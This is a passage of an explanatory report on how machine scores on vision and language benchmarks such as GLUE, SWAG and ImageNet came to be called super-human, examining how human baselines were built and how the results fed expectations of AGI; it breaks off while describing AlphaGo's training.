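# Super-human benchmark scores in vision and language, and why they were read as signs of near-term AGI

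## Benchmarks, human baselines and AGI: the basic terms

From 2011 on, machine-learning systems scored higher than people on narrow tests that involved naming traffic signs, matching faces, sorting photographs into categories, and answering questions about a paragraph of text. Researchers and journalists called such results "super-human", and some of them took the results as signs that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches people across most cognitive tasks, was near. How well the scores support that conclusion depends on how researchers built the tests and where they got the human scores for comparison.

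### How a benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Its makers already know the correct answers and count how many the system gets right. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, credits benchmarks with much of the progress in AI, because they are easy to rerun and the same for every competitor.

In a hypothetical benchmark, a system must tell favourable restaurant reviews from unfavourable ones. The benchmark's makers collect 11,000 reviews and pay annotators to label each. They publish 10,000 of them with their labels as the training set, which developers use to adjust a system until its answers mostly agree with the labels. The other 1,000 reviews form the test set. The makers publish these reviews but keep the labels on their own server, because a developer who had the labels could train on them, and the score would then measure memory.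 A team runs its system on the test set, uploads its 1,000 answers and gets back a score, such as 92% correct. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks systems by their scores.

Many benchmarks combine several tasks. *GLUE* (General Language Understanding Evaluation; Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine English sentence tasks and ranked systems by the simple average of their task scores. An average can hide differences on individual tasks. Suppose one system scores 92, 80 and 65 on three tasks and another scores 95, 90 and 52. Both average 79, but if the third task offers two choices, the second system does little better than guessing on it.

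Most of the language systems that passed the human mark did so after fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on examples of the task in the test. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) showed in *BERT* that this step can be small. They first trained a network of 340 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to fill in words missing from ordinary text. For each GLUE task, they then added one thin layer that turns the network's output into a choice of answer, and went through the task's training examples three times, adjusting the whole network as they went. For a task with two possible answers, the new layer has about 2,000 parameters. BERT's GLUE average therefore combines the scores of separate models, each fine-tuned for one task from the same original network.

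### Where the human number comes from

A human baseline is the score that particular people got on a benchmark under particular conditions. A super-human score is a machine score above the published baseline, and by itself it is not evidence of ability outside the test. The term "super-human" suggests more than that, perhaps because people associate it with chess, where IBM's Deep Blue had to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) complain that language researchers, by contrast, often estimate the human baseline naively or vaguely. The best-known human baseline in computer vision, for the photograph collection ImageNet, comes mainly from one researcher's answers.

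*Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) describes in unusual detail how the human baseline for GLUE was made. Nangia and Bowman hired crowdworkers, people who label data on an online platform for a payment per item. Each worker practised on 20 items per task, with the answers available for checking, and those who got at least 65% right went on to label the test items. For every task but the smallest, Nangia and Bowman drew 500 items at random from the test set, collected answers to each from five different workers, took the majority answer and sent the results to GLUE's organisers for scoring. The average score was 87.1. They call this a conservative estimate, and a different choice at almost any step would have changed the number.

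The restaurant reviews show by how much. Suppose that 6 reviews in every 100 carry a label that nearly any reader would dispute (the annotator took sarcasm at face value, for instance), so that everybody gets those wrong. On the other 94 an unpractised crowdworker is right nine times in ten. One such worker scores 0.94 × 0.90, or 84.6%. Now let five workers answer every review, and count only the majority. If their slips are independent, at least three of the five are right on 99.1% of the ordinary reviews:

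$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.9^{k}\,0.1^{5-k}\approx 0.991$$

The human baseline is now 93.2%, although nobody has become any better at reading reviews. Let practice raise a worker's accuracy on the ordinary reviews to 94%, and let professional editors reach 97%, and the possible baselines look like this:

| Who answers (invented figures) | One person | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers without practice | 84.6% | 93.2% |
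| Crowdworkers after practice | 88.4% | 93.8% |
| Professional editors | 91.2% | 94.0% |

A system that scores 90% is super-human compared with a single crowdworker, practised or not, but below human level compared with a single editor or any panel of five. Real people tend to get the same items wrong, so real panels gain less from voting than these hypothetical ones, but voting still raises their scores.

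Voting does not improve the panel's score on the six disputed labels, because every member gets them wrong. A system can learn to match those labels through training. Ten thousand labelled examples may be enough for it to pick up the annotators' habits and quirks, and it could then score 97% and beat every baseline in the table. Some of its lead would come from having learned how these annotators label.

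Something close to this seems to have happened on one GLUE task, which asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. BERT scored 72.1 and the crowdworkers 59.5 on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write short instructions that matched the official labels, and their workers saw only 20 examples, compared with BERT's 364,000. When they fine-tuned BERT on only 500 examples, its score fell to 51.2, below the workers' score.

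The human baseline also depended on who was tested. On GLUE's task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical, linguistics PhD students in an earlier study had scored 4.9 points higher than Nangia and Bowman's crowdworkers. Both scores used the majority judgment of five people.

A human baseline can differ depending on whether it comes from one person or a vote, as it did in SWAG, a test in which the system reads a sentence and picks the most plausible of four continuations. In *SWAG*, Zellers and colleagues (2018) reported that their own expert annotator scored 85.0% and five crowdworkers voting together scored 88%. BERT then scored 86.3%, which was super-human when compared with the expert but not with the crowd.

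Both of SWAG's human figures are also imprecise, because they come from only 100 items. The standard error of a score $p$ on $n$ items is roughly $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which for 85% on 100 items is 3.6 percentage points. The expert's true accuracy could easily be between 78% and 92%, a range that includes the scores of BERT and the crowd. With 500 items, the number Nangia and Bowman used, the standard error drops to 1.6 points.

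The physical conditions of the test can matter more than any of this. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested people on 960 questions about images, taken from ten existing benchmarks, under four viewing conditions. People got 66.9% right in the hardest condition, where they saw the image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and 81.0% in the easiest, where they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. On one benchmark, the gap between conditions reached 24 points. Of the 20 models tested on the same questions, 13 outscored people in the hardest condition and 6 outscored people in the easiest. Kang and colleagues also reviewed 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of this kind. They found no human baseline in 52 of them, and only one of the rest stated a time limit.

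*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Google DeepMind, proposes a human baseline for judging general ability. Researchers would test a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, giving them the same instructions and tools as the machine. For each ability, they would then report the share of those people the machine outscores. GLUE's baseline, a single average from a pool of crowdworkers, was never meant for judging general ability.

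### Saturation

A benchmark can stay useful after machines pass the human baseline. What ends its use is saturation: the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, require two things before they call a benchmark saturated. The top systems must be statistically indistinguishable, and their scores must be approaching the benchmark's apparent ceiling. To measure the crowding at the top they use an index

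$$S=\exp(-R^2)$$

where $R$ is the gap between the first and the fifth system divided by the standard error of that gap. (They treat a test of $n$ items as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$, so that very large tests do not dominate.)

Suppose the top five systems score between 86% and 97% on the 1,000 restaurant reviews. All five are super-human relative to the single unpractised crowdworker, but $S$ is low, at about 0.08, and readers can still tell from the leaderboard which system is better. If a year later the top five all score between 96% and 97%, $S$ is about 0.95, and their order is mostly noise. Akhtar and colleagues found saturation in nearly half of the 60 language benchmarks they examined, more often in the older ones. A benchmark can therefore become saturated years after machines first pass the human score on it.

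### AGI and where the term came from

Definitions of AGI differ in how much they require. In a profile of Shane Legg, a co-founder of the laboratory DeepMind, TIME described AGI as an AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can, which is close to how this report uses the term. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which no leaderboard measures directly.

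Definitions of AGI have also shifted. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. The definitions narrowed to cognitive work, and later to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection, which is the kind of work a benchmark can sample.

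According to Mitchell, the term AGI caught on among computer scientists who felt, in the late 1990s and early 2000s, that their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess and had lost sight of broadly capable machines. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) criticizes narrow systems more sharply, arguing that the intelligence that solves the problem is largely the programmer's. Not everyone in the field accepted the distinction. Joanna Bryson, who was doing AI research at the time, told Scientific American that the label was "a pejorative" for everybody else's work, and that some of the supposedly frivolous work, such as research on games, later helped advance machine intelligence.

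Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the phrase in a 1997 paper, but the people who later spread it apparently didn't know that. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level capabilities. Its working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". But Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date his suggestion to 2001, and *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* credits the term jointly to Goertzel, Legg and Peter Voss. Springer published the book, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), in November 2006.

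Very few people worked on the subject then. Goertzel told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that finding enough contributors for the book took some digging around. Goertzel (2007) lamented "distressingly little research in this area", though he had noticed a few workshops on human-level intelligence at mainstream conferences. Andrew Ng, who co-organised one such workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, recalls in *Artificial General Intelligence: Hope or Hype?* that the topic was controversial and the interested group very small. *Toward the Starting Line* (2017) still described AGI research as outside mainstream AI.

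The founders of the AGI field already had a near-term goal before any of these benchmark scores existed, which complicates any account in which the scores turned AGI from distant speculation into a near prospect. Goertzel and Pennachin distinguished their field from ordinary AI by its being "explicitly focused on engineering general intelligence in the short term". Few others shared that goal at the time. What changed in the following decade, if anything, was how many other people took it seriously, and who they were.

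By September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, had announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman had said that for him personally "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. The narrow scores of the intervening years are an obvious possible reason why the idea spread from a small circle to the heads of large companies. Other possible reasons are victories at board games, new laboratories with AGI in their mission statements, and chatbots. It is also hard to infer general ability from a narrow score, since, as Chollet argues, a person can only become good at chess by using a general ability to learn, while a machine can do so without one. The scores therefore raise two questions. The first is which human marks machines really passed and what that could show about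 the distance to AGI. The second is what researchers, companies and forecasters concluded from the scores at the time.

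## From traffic signs to ImageNet: vision systems pass the human score, 2011–2017

Machines had caught up with people on other vision tests before ImageNet. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), which announced the ImageNet result, listed traffic signs, faces and handwritten digits as tasks that neural networks already did about as well as people or better. The traffic signs came from a 2011 contest on German signs, in which Dan Cireşan and his colleagues entered a group of networks and averaged their answers. The best-known system for faces was Facebook's DeepFace, from 2014, which did face verification, or deciding whether two photographs show the same person.

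These tasks simplify what the machine has to look at. A traffic sign has one of a few dozen standard designs, which engineers chose because drivers can tell them apart at a glance. Andrej Karpathy (2014), in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, pointed out that a face-verification system may accept only faces that are already centred and aligned. ImageNet's photographs come from the open web, cover 1,000 categories, and vary in lighting, angle and clutter. Karpathy, who worked in the Stanford laboratory that ran the ImageNet contest, doubted at first that machines could be near human level on such pictures.

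### The ImageNet challenge and its scoring rule

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted under the nouns of WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. By August 2014 it held about 14 million images under 21,841 headings. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a yearly contest, begun in 2010, that used 1,000 of these headings. From 2012 to 2014 the contest kept the same images, with about 1.2 million for training, 50,000 for validation (checking progress during development) and 100,000 for the test. The organisers kept the test labels on their server.

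The ImageNet challenge's 1,000 categories mix everyday things such as pizza, velvet, cowboy boots and restaurants with obscure birds and monkeys. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test fine distinctions, bringing the number of breeds to 120. With 100 test images per category, dogs account for 12,000 of the 100,000 test images.

To fill a category, the organisers searched for its name on several image search engines, in English and in other languages. They showed the results to crowdworkers along with a definition, and asked whether each picture contained the object. Several workers voted on each picture, and the organisers kept it only if a convincing majority said yes. Hard categories such as "Burmese cat" needed more votes than easy ones such as "cat". When Russakovsky and colleagues later checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found 5 wrong labels.

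A correct label can still be incomplete. A photograph with the label "strawberry" may also show an apple, and since each image has only one official label, a system that answers "apple" would lose the point. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses per image. The top-5 error is the share of images for which none of the five matches the official label:

$$\text{error}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j\in\{1,\dots,5\}} d_{ij}$$

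Here $N$ is the number of images, and $d_{ij}$ is 0 if guess $j$ on image $i$ matches the label and 1 if it doesn't. Five random guesses give an error of 99.5%, which is exactly what one entry scored in 2014. The winners did rather better:

| Year | Winning team | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (University of Toronto) | 16.4% |
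| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% |

The large drop in 2012 came with a change of method. Earlier winners described each picture with features that researchers designed by hand, then trained a fairly simple classifier on those descriptions. SuperVision, now called AlexNet, was a convolutional neural network with 60 million parameters. Such a network slides small filters across the image, feeds their outputs to further layers of filters, and learns all the filters from the training images. The runner-up that year, which still used hand-designed features, had an error of 26.2%. By 2014 almost every team used convolutional networks.

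### Where the 5.1% came from

When the 2014 results arrived, Karpathy wanted to know how a person would do on the same test. He explained that human error would not be zero, even though people had supplied the labels, because the crowdworkers had answered an easier question. They might see a dog beside the word "Kelpie" and a definition, and only had to say yes or no, while a person taking the test had to find "Kelpie" among 1,000 names.

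Karpathy built a web page that showed the test image on one side and the 1,000 categories on the other, each with 13 sample images from the training set. The list grouped similar categories, such as motor vehicles, and the annotator could also search it by text. For each image, the annotator clicked on five categories.

Karpathy had difficulty finding people to label the images. He considered using crowdworkers and then paid undergraduates, before organising a labelling session in his own laboratory, where people already knew the dataset. His colleagues kept overlooking categories, and their error rates were still as high as 13 to 15% after he used GoogLeNet's predictions to shorten the list to about 100. He concluded that he would have to train himself to get anywhere near GoogLeNet's accuracy. He practised on 500 validation images and then labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute,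 or about 25 hours for the test alone. Easy images took seconds, while a dog, bird or monkey could take several minutes.

In September 2014, a well-practised person could still beat the best machine. Russakovsky and colleagues, who call Karpathy "annotator A1", report that his top-5 error was 5.1% and GoogLeNet's was 6.8% on the same 1,500 images. They compared the two rates with a z-test and got a one-sided p-value of 0.022, so the human lead was probably real. Their test treats the two sets of answers as if they came from different images. A paired test, which counts only the images that exactly one of the two got right, is slightly better. Their figures imply that Karpathy alone was right on 72 images and GoogLeNet alone on 46, which gives a paired p-value of about 0.008.

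A second annotator, A2, practised on 100 images and labelled 258 test images before stopping. A2's error was 12.0%, and in nearly half of those errors A2 had never considered the right category. GoogLeNet's error on the same 258 images was 5.8%. The first annotator had done better than GoogLeNet, and the obvious differences between the two people were practice and patience.

Both annotators had labelled 204 of the images. They were both right on 174, only A1 was right on 19, only A2 on 6, and neither on 5. Russakovsky and colleagues used these numbers to estimate an "optimistic" human error, counting an image as correct if at least one of the two got it right. That gives 5 out of 204, or 2.4%, against 4.9% for GoogLeNet. The estimate is optimistic because it allows the pair up to ten guesses per image, whereas a real pair would have to choose five together without knowing whose were right.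 It does suggest that people make different mistakes, and that a team of them would therefore do better than A1 alone.

Unlike GLUE's human baseline, which came from crowdworkers with little practice, the ImageNet baseline came from a person chosen for doing well. Karpathy gave up on easier ways of getting a human score because the people they produced lost to GoogLeNet, and the score he kept was the best one available. He acknowledged this in a February 2015 update: "Human accuracy is not a point. It lives on a tradeoff curve." People become more accurate with effort and expertise, and the 5.1% error rate reflects about a week of one researcher's effort. On his website, Karpathy mentions that people jokingly call him the "reference human for ImageNet", which fairly describes how the field used his score.

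He also put the labelling page online and invited visitors to try to beat GoogLeNet. Five people tried it without training for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). They labelled between 74% and 89% of the images correctly, with a median of 81%. The figure is rough, because the participants were the researchers and their friends and had no time limit, but the median error of 19% is almost four times Karpathy's. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, by Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), reported a much larger repeat of Karpathy's test, with five trained people.

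### What people and machines got wrong

Karpathy's 5.1% corresponds to 76 wrong images and GoogLeNet's 6.8% to 102. They had only 30 in common. Russakovsky and colleagues went through both sets by hand and sorted most of them by cause:

| Cause of the error | Karpathy (76 errors) | GoogLeNet (102 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine distinctions, such as dog breeds | 28 | 7 |
| Didn't think of the category | 18 | – |
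| 13 sample images too few | 4 | – |
| Several listed objects in one photograph | 12 | 24 |
| Wrong official label | about 5 | about 5 |
| Small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
| Photo filter that distorts colour or contrast | 0 | 13 |
| Drawing, statue, toy or other abstract form | 0 | 6 |

GoogLeNet failed on images of a standing person wearing sunglasses and a small ant on a flower stem. No person in the experiment missed an object because it was small. People use the rest of the scene, so they can guess that a few barely visible feathers near somebody's hand are probably a quill. The human errors came mostly from not thinking of the right category. Once someone pointed it out to Karpathy, he could usually see that it fitted the picture.

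The machines' results by category show the same contrast. For each category, Russakovsky and colleagues took the best score of any entry from 2012 to 2014. Accuracy averaged 97.0% on natural things and 92.8% on man-made things. The natural things included dog breeds that few adults can tell apart, such as Norfolk and Norwich terriers. The hardest categories, where accuracy fell as low as 59%, included things familiar to most adults, such as "hook", "water bottle", "velvet" and "restaurant".

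Without the 46 errors he made because he didn't know a breed or species or forgot that a category existed, Karpathy would have made 30 errors in 1,500 images, or 2.0%. He similarly estimated that a group of very dedicated experts might reach 3%, with 2% as an optimistic limit. A machine with a 4.9% error rate could therefore beat his score by recognising more breeds and species, while still making mistakes about sunglasses that no person would make. The organisers' decision in 2012 to add dog breeds probably made the human score easier to beat.

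### February 2015

In a post on 10 February 2015, *Microsoft Researchers’ Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone* (Eckel, 2015), Microsoft announced that Kaiming He and colleagues at its Beijing research laboratory had reached a top-5 error of 4.94% on the 100,000 test images. The team described this as the first published result to surpass the reported human level.

They had made two technical changes to the usual kind of network, and both concern what happens inside a single layer. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function called the activation. The standard activation at the time, the rectifier, leaves a positive sum as it is and turns a negative one into zero. He and colleagues replaced it with

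$$f(y)=\begin{cases} y & \text{if } y>0\\ a\,y & \text{if } y\le 0\end{cases}$$

where the network learns the number $a$ during training, together with its weights. With $a=0$ this is the old rectifier. With $a=0.25$, the value from which they started, a sum of −2 becomes −0.5, so the next layer still receives some information about how negative it was. After training, $a$ averaged about 0.6 in the first layer, whose filters mostly detect edges and textures, and less than 0.3 in most of the later layers. On a test network of 14 layers the change reduced the top-5 error from 13.34% to 12.75%, at almost no cost in computation.

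Their other change concerned the random weights with which training begins. If these are too small, the signal shrinks at every layer and little of it reaches the end of the network. If they are too large, it explodes. For a unit with $n$ inputs, each layer multiplies the variance of the signal by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,n\,\mathrm{Var}[w]$$

where $\mathrm{Var}[w]$ is the variance of the starting weights. The factor of one half is there because the rectifier throws away the negative half of the signal. He and colleagues set $\mathrm{Var}[w]=2/n$, which makes the product exactly 1, so the signal keeps its size however many layers it crosses. An older formula ignored the rectifier and set the variance to $1/n$. The signal's variance then halves at every layer, and after 30 layers about a billionth of it is left.

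In the experiments, a 22-layer network trained under either formula but began to improve sooner under the new one. A 30-layer network learned nothing under the old formula and trained properly under the new one. However, its error of 16.59% was higher than the 14-layer network's, so the ability to train very deep networks had not yet improved accuracy.

Neither change explains most of the improvement. The best earlier single network, from Oxford, had an error of 7.1% on the validation images. He and colleagues started from a similar 19-layer network with the ordinary rectifier and got 6.51%. They credited that gain mainly to training the whole network at once, whereas the Oxford group had trained a shallower one first. The learnable activation lowered the error to 6.28%. A larger network, expanded mainly by adding filters to each layer, reached 5.71%. The rest of the improvement came from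 combining six networks, which gave 4.94% on the test images.

Six networks together beat Karpathy, but he answered alone, and combining networks helps in much the same way as a panel's vote. The best single network, with a top-5 error of 5.71%, did not beat him. Allowing five guesses also favors the network, or at least hides how often its first guess was wrong, which was on 21.6% of the validation images for the best single network. Russakovsky and colleagues reported only top-5 error for people, so we can't tell whether a person would have done better or worse than the network with a single guess.

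Kaiming He and colleagues cautioned that their result "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision on object recognition in general". They expected machines to be better at telling species apart, and gave the coucal (a bird), the komondor (a dog) and the yellow lady's slipper (an orchid) as examples that their system got right. But they said machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects, in cases that are trivial for people. Their system made no errors in 113 of the 1,000 categories, but it missed 49% of the letter openers, 38% of the spotlights and 36% of the restaurants. It labelled some of the restaurant pictures as a plate, a goblet or red wine, which might well have been in the photograph.

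Jian Sun, the senior member of the team, told Eckel that computers are better than people at telling one breed of sheep from another, but are not perfect at telling a sheep from a cow, which people do easily.

### Whether 4.94% is less than 5.1%

The difference between the two scores is also too small to support the word "surpass". Karpathy labelled a sample of 1,500 images, so his true error rate over the whole test set is uncertain. The standard error of his score is

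$$\sqrt{\frac{0.051\times 0.949}{1500}}\approx 0.0057$$

or 0.57 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from 4.0% to 6.2%, and 4.94% is well inside it. The machine's own score is far more precise, because it comes from 100,000 images, but that doesn't help when the human score is so uncertain.

On 1,500 photographs, Karpathy's 5.1% error rate means 76 wrong answers, and the model's 4.94% would mean 74. About five of those photographs have a wrong official label, which is more than the two-answer difference. To shrink his margin of error to the size of the gap, Karpathy would have had to label about 73,000 images, which would take over 1,200 hours at one a minute.

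So the February result supports the claim that six networks combined did about as well as one well-practised person under a five-guess rule. That was remarkable for a program in 2015, but people who repeated the number tended to drop its conditions. Eckel wrote in his post that the system eclipsed "the abilities of people". Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google, who reported a slightly better score at almost the same time, compared it with the accuracy of "human raters", in the plural. *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018), a survey of the field, gave 5% simply as the human error for the task.

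Ioffe and Szegedy reached an error of 4.82% with a technique they called batch normalization. While a network trains, changes to early layers alter the range of numbers that later layers receive, so the later layers have to keep readjusting. Batch normalization rescales each layer's inputs to a standard average and spread, using the small batch of images the network is currently training on. It let an existing image classifier reach the same accuracy in one fourteenth of the training steps. They too combined several networks for the record score. By 14 February, Karpathy had noted that several reported results were below his own error of 5.1%.

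### Baidu and the submission limit

The test came under strain once the best teams were only a tenth or two of a percentage point apart. The Chinese search company Baidu was also competing. *Deep Image* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2015) describes its system, which ran on a purpose-built supercomputer, and the team revised the paper as their scores improved. Kaiming He and colleagues knew of a Baidu result of 5.98%, and Eckel's post mentions 5.33%. The May version gave an error of 4.58%, lower than both Microsoft's and Google's.

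ImageNet (2015) reported on 19 May that a group had opened several accounts to get around the test server's limit of two submissions a week. On 2 June it identified the group as a team from Baidu. The team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, when the limit would have allowed about 48. It made more than 40 of them in one five-day period in March.

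The organisers gave two reasons why extra submissions mattered even though the test labels were still secret. A team can submit many slightly different versions of its system and publish the best score, which rewards luck. It can also use test scores to decide what to work on next, which gradually turns the test set into a kind of training set.

Suppose a team tests 200 versions of a system on 100,000 images, and every version has a true error of 4.7%. Each measured score has a standard error of about 0.07 points. If the versions' errors were independent, the luckiest version would score about 0.18 points too low, at about 4.5%. Real versions of one system make mostly the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. Luck alone probably doesn't account for all of Baidu's 0.24-point lead over Google. But Google led Microsoft by only 0.12 points, so an advantage of this kind was large enough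 to change the ranking.

The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's, and asked it not to use the server or enter the challenge for 12 months. Wu apologised on the team's behalf for what he called a mistake. In July the authors withdrew *Deep Image*, citing "a mistake related to ImageNet server submission". Stephen Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that Baidu had dismissed a team leader who, according to the company, had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit.

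The Baidu case has little bearing on whether machines had passed Karpathy's score, since Microsoft and Google had also reported error rates below his 5.1%. It does show how much a few tenths of a point mattered to a leading company. The organisers said in their first notice that new results on the challenge attracted attention from industry and the popular press.

### ResNet, and which year machines passed people

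ImageNet announced the results of the 2015 challenge on 10 December. He, Zhang, Ren and Sun, who had reported the 4.94%, now had a 152-layer network called ResNet and a top-5 error of 3.57%. In February their deeper networks had done worse than shallower ones. ResNet avoided this by adding the input of each small group of layers to its output. A group that can't improve the signal can then leave it almost unchanged, so an extra layer no longer does much harm.

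An error of 3.57% is below Karpathy's entire interval of 4.0% to 6.2%, so it is reasonable to say that by the end of 2015 the best system was better at this test than he had been. That score again came from several networks combined. AI Impacts quotes an error of 4.49% on the validation images for a single ResNet, which is below his 5.1% but within the interval.

The year in which machines passed people on ImageNet depends on which people one has in mind:

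| Human baseline | Top-5 error | First system below it |
|---|---|---|
| Median of five untrained people (AI Impacts) | 19% | SuperVision, 2012 (16.4%) |
| Karpathy's laboratory colleagues, at worst | 13–15% | Clarifai, 2013 (11.7%) |
| Annotator A2 | 12.0% | Clarifai, 2013 (11.7%) |
| Karpathy (A1) | 5.1% | Microsoft, February 2015 (4.94%) |
| Lower end of Karpathy's interval | 4.0% | ResNet, December 2015 (3.57%) |
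| Karpathy's estimate for a group of dedicated experts | 3% | None by the end of 2015 |
| "Optimistic" pair of A1 and A2 | 2.4% | None by the end of 2015 |

Some of these rows are weak. Clarifai's lead over A2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in a score on 258 images, and the 3% is an estimate for a group nobody had assembled. The sensible answers still range from 2012 to some time after 2015. If Karpathy had stopped after 100 practice images, as A2 did, the headlines about super-human vision might have appeared when GoogLeNet won in 2014, or a year earlier.

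The speed of improvement can be measured without a human baseline. The best error fell from 28.2% to 3.57% in five years, a factor of almost eight, on images that stayed the same for most of that time. AI Impacts estimates that image classification took more than 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person, then only three more to reach Karpathy's. This speed was arguably better evidence of how fast machines would improve at other tasks than the fact that they had passed the human score, though it came from one task with 1.2 million labelled examples. In September 2014, Karpathy wrote that people would soon need significant effort, expertise and time to stay ahead of the machines. Five months later, he said he was astonished at how quickly they had passed him.

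## AGI becomes a stated goal, 2010–2018

At least one laboratory set out to build AGI before machines had outscored people on any of these vision tests. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Hodson recounts in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis, speaking at a conference in San Francisco that August, began to say what he wanted to build, stalled, and then said "AGI". By the spring of 2018 the term was much easier to use in public. OpenAI had written it into its charter, and MIT offered a course named Artificial General Intelligence, for which OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever gave the talk *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play* (2018).

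Machines passed Karpathy's ImageNet score between those two dates. That timing fits the idea that vision scores made AGI a respectable goal, but it fits several other explanations equally well. The people involved wrote a fair amount about their reasons, and two surveys show what the wider field expected.

### What experts expected in 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a questionnaire that they sent to four groups of experts between November 2012 and May 2013. They avoided the term AGI, because they thought it would associate the survey with a particular camp. They asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Each respondent named the years by which the chance of such a machine would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, assuming that science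 went on without major disruption. These are the median answers:

| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
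| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

People at the AGI conferences, who were already committed to the idea of AGI, supplied 72 of the 170 replies and strongly influenced the overall median of 2040. The median among the most-cited authors was 2050, though fewer than a third of them answered. Some respondents chose very distant years, which raised the overall mean for the 50% date to 2081, and seven said the chance would never reach 50%.

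Deep learning probably had little to do with these dates. AlexNet had won the ImageNet contest only months before, and when Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches would contribute most, 39.6% of respondents picked neural networks, compared with 47.9% for cognitive science. A smaller poll at a 2011 conference, which Müller and Bostrom also cite, had already produced a median of 2050. Respondents at a Dartmouth conference in 2006 were far more sceptical, with 81% of 123 saying that machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence or would never do it. But that poll asked about a more demanding achievement and surveyed a different group.

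A typical expert in 2013 already gave even odds of human-level machines by about the middle of the century, but hardly any were trying to build one. Müller and Bostrom wrote that most researchers worked on specific problems and treated general AI only as a long-term guiding idea, while "a small minority" wanted to pursue it directly. If scores on narrow benchmarks changed anything, they may have changed what people were willing to work on and fund more than the dates they would have given in a survey.

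### DeepMind's evidence came from games

Hassabis (2016), a lecture given at Oxford on 24 February, set out DeepMind's plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. He had described the same mission in 2015, when International Business Times reported that he compared the company to the Apollo programme. At Oxford he defined AGI as AI built from the start to be flexible, adaptive and inventive, so that it can cope with the unexpected. He contrasted this with Deep Blue, which could beat Kasparov at chess but couldn't have played noughts and crosses without being reprogrammed from scratch.

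His first piece of evidence was DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the 1980s. Google DeepMind says it learned 49 of them and lists it among the company's early breakthroughs. DQN combined a deep neural network with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn more reward. For each frame it received the screen's pixels, about 30,000 numbers, and its goal was to maximise the score. It wasn't given the rules or told which object on the screen it controlled.

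In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a bat to knock bricks out of a wall. DeepMind's DQN missed most balls at first, but played about as well as any person after 300 games. After 200 more, it had learned to dig a tunnel at the side and send the ball behind the wall, a better strategy that its programmers hadn't known about. DeepMind used the same program with the same settings for every game, which mattered more to Hassabis than any one score. He called the program a general AI "within the constraints of Atari games".

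AlphaGo, his second example, played the board game Go. By his figures a typical position in Go allows about 200 moves, compared with 20 in chess, so a program can't search through all the continuations. It also needs some way to judge who is ahead, and for Go nobody had managed to write down rules for that. DeepMind had networks learn both skills:

1. One network studied 100,000 games between strong amateurs and learned to predict their moves. It then played against itself millions of times, until it beat its original version in 80% of games.
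2. The improved network played another 30 million games against itself. DeepMind took one position from each and trained a second network to predict the winner from the position alone.
3. During a match, the first network narrows the search to a few plausible moves, and the second judges the resulting positions without playing them out to the end.

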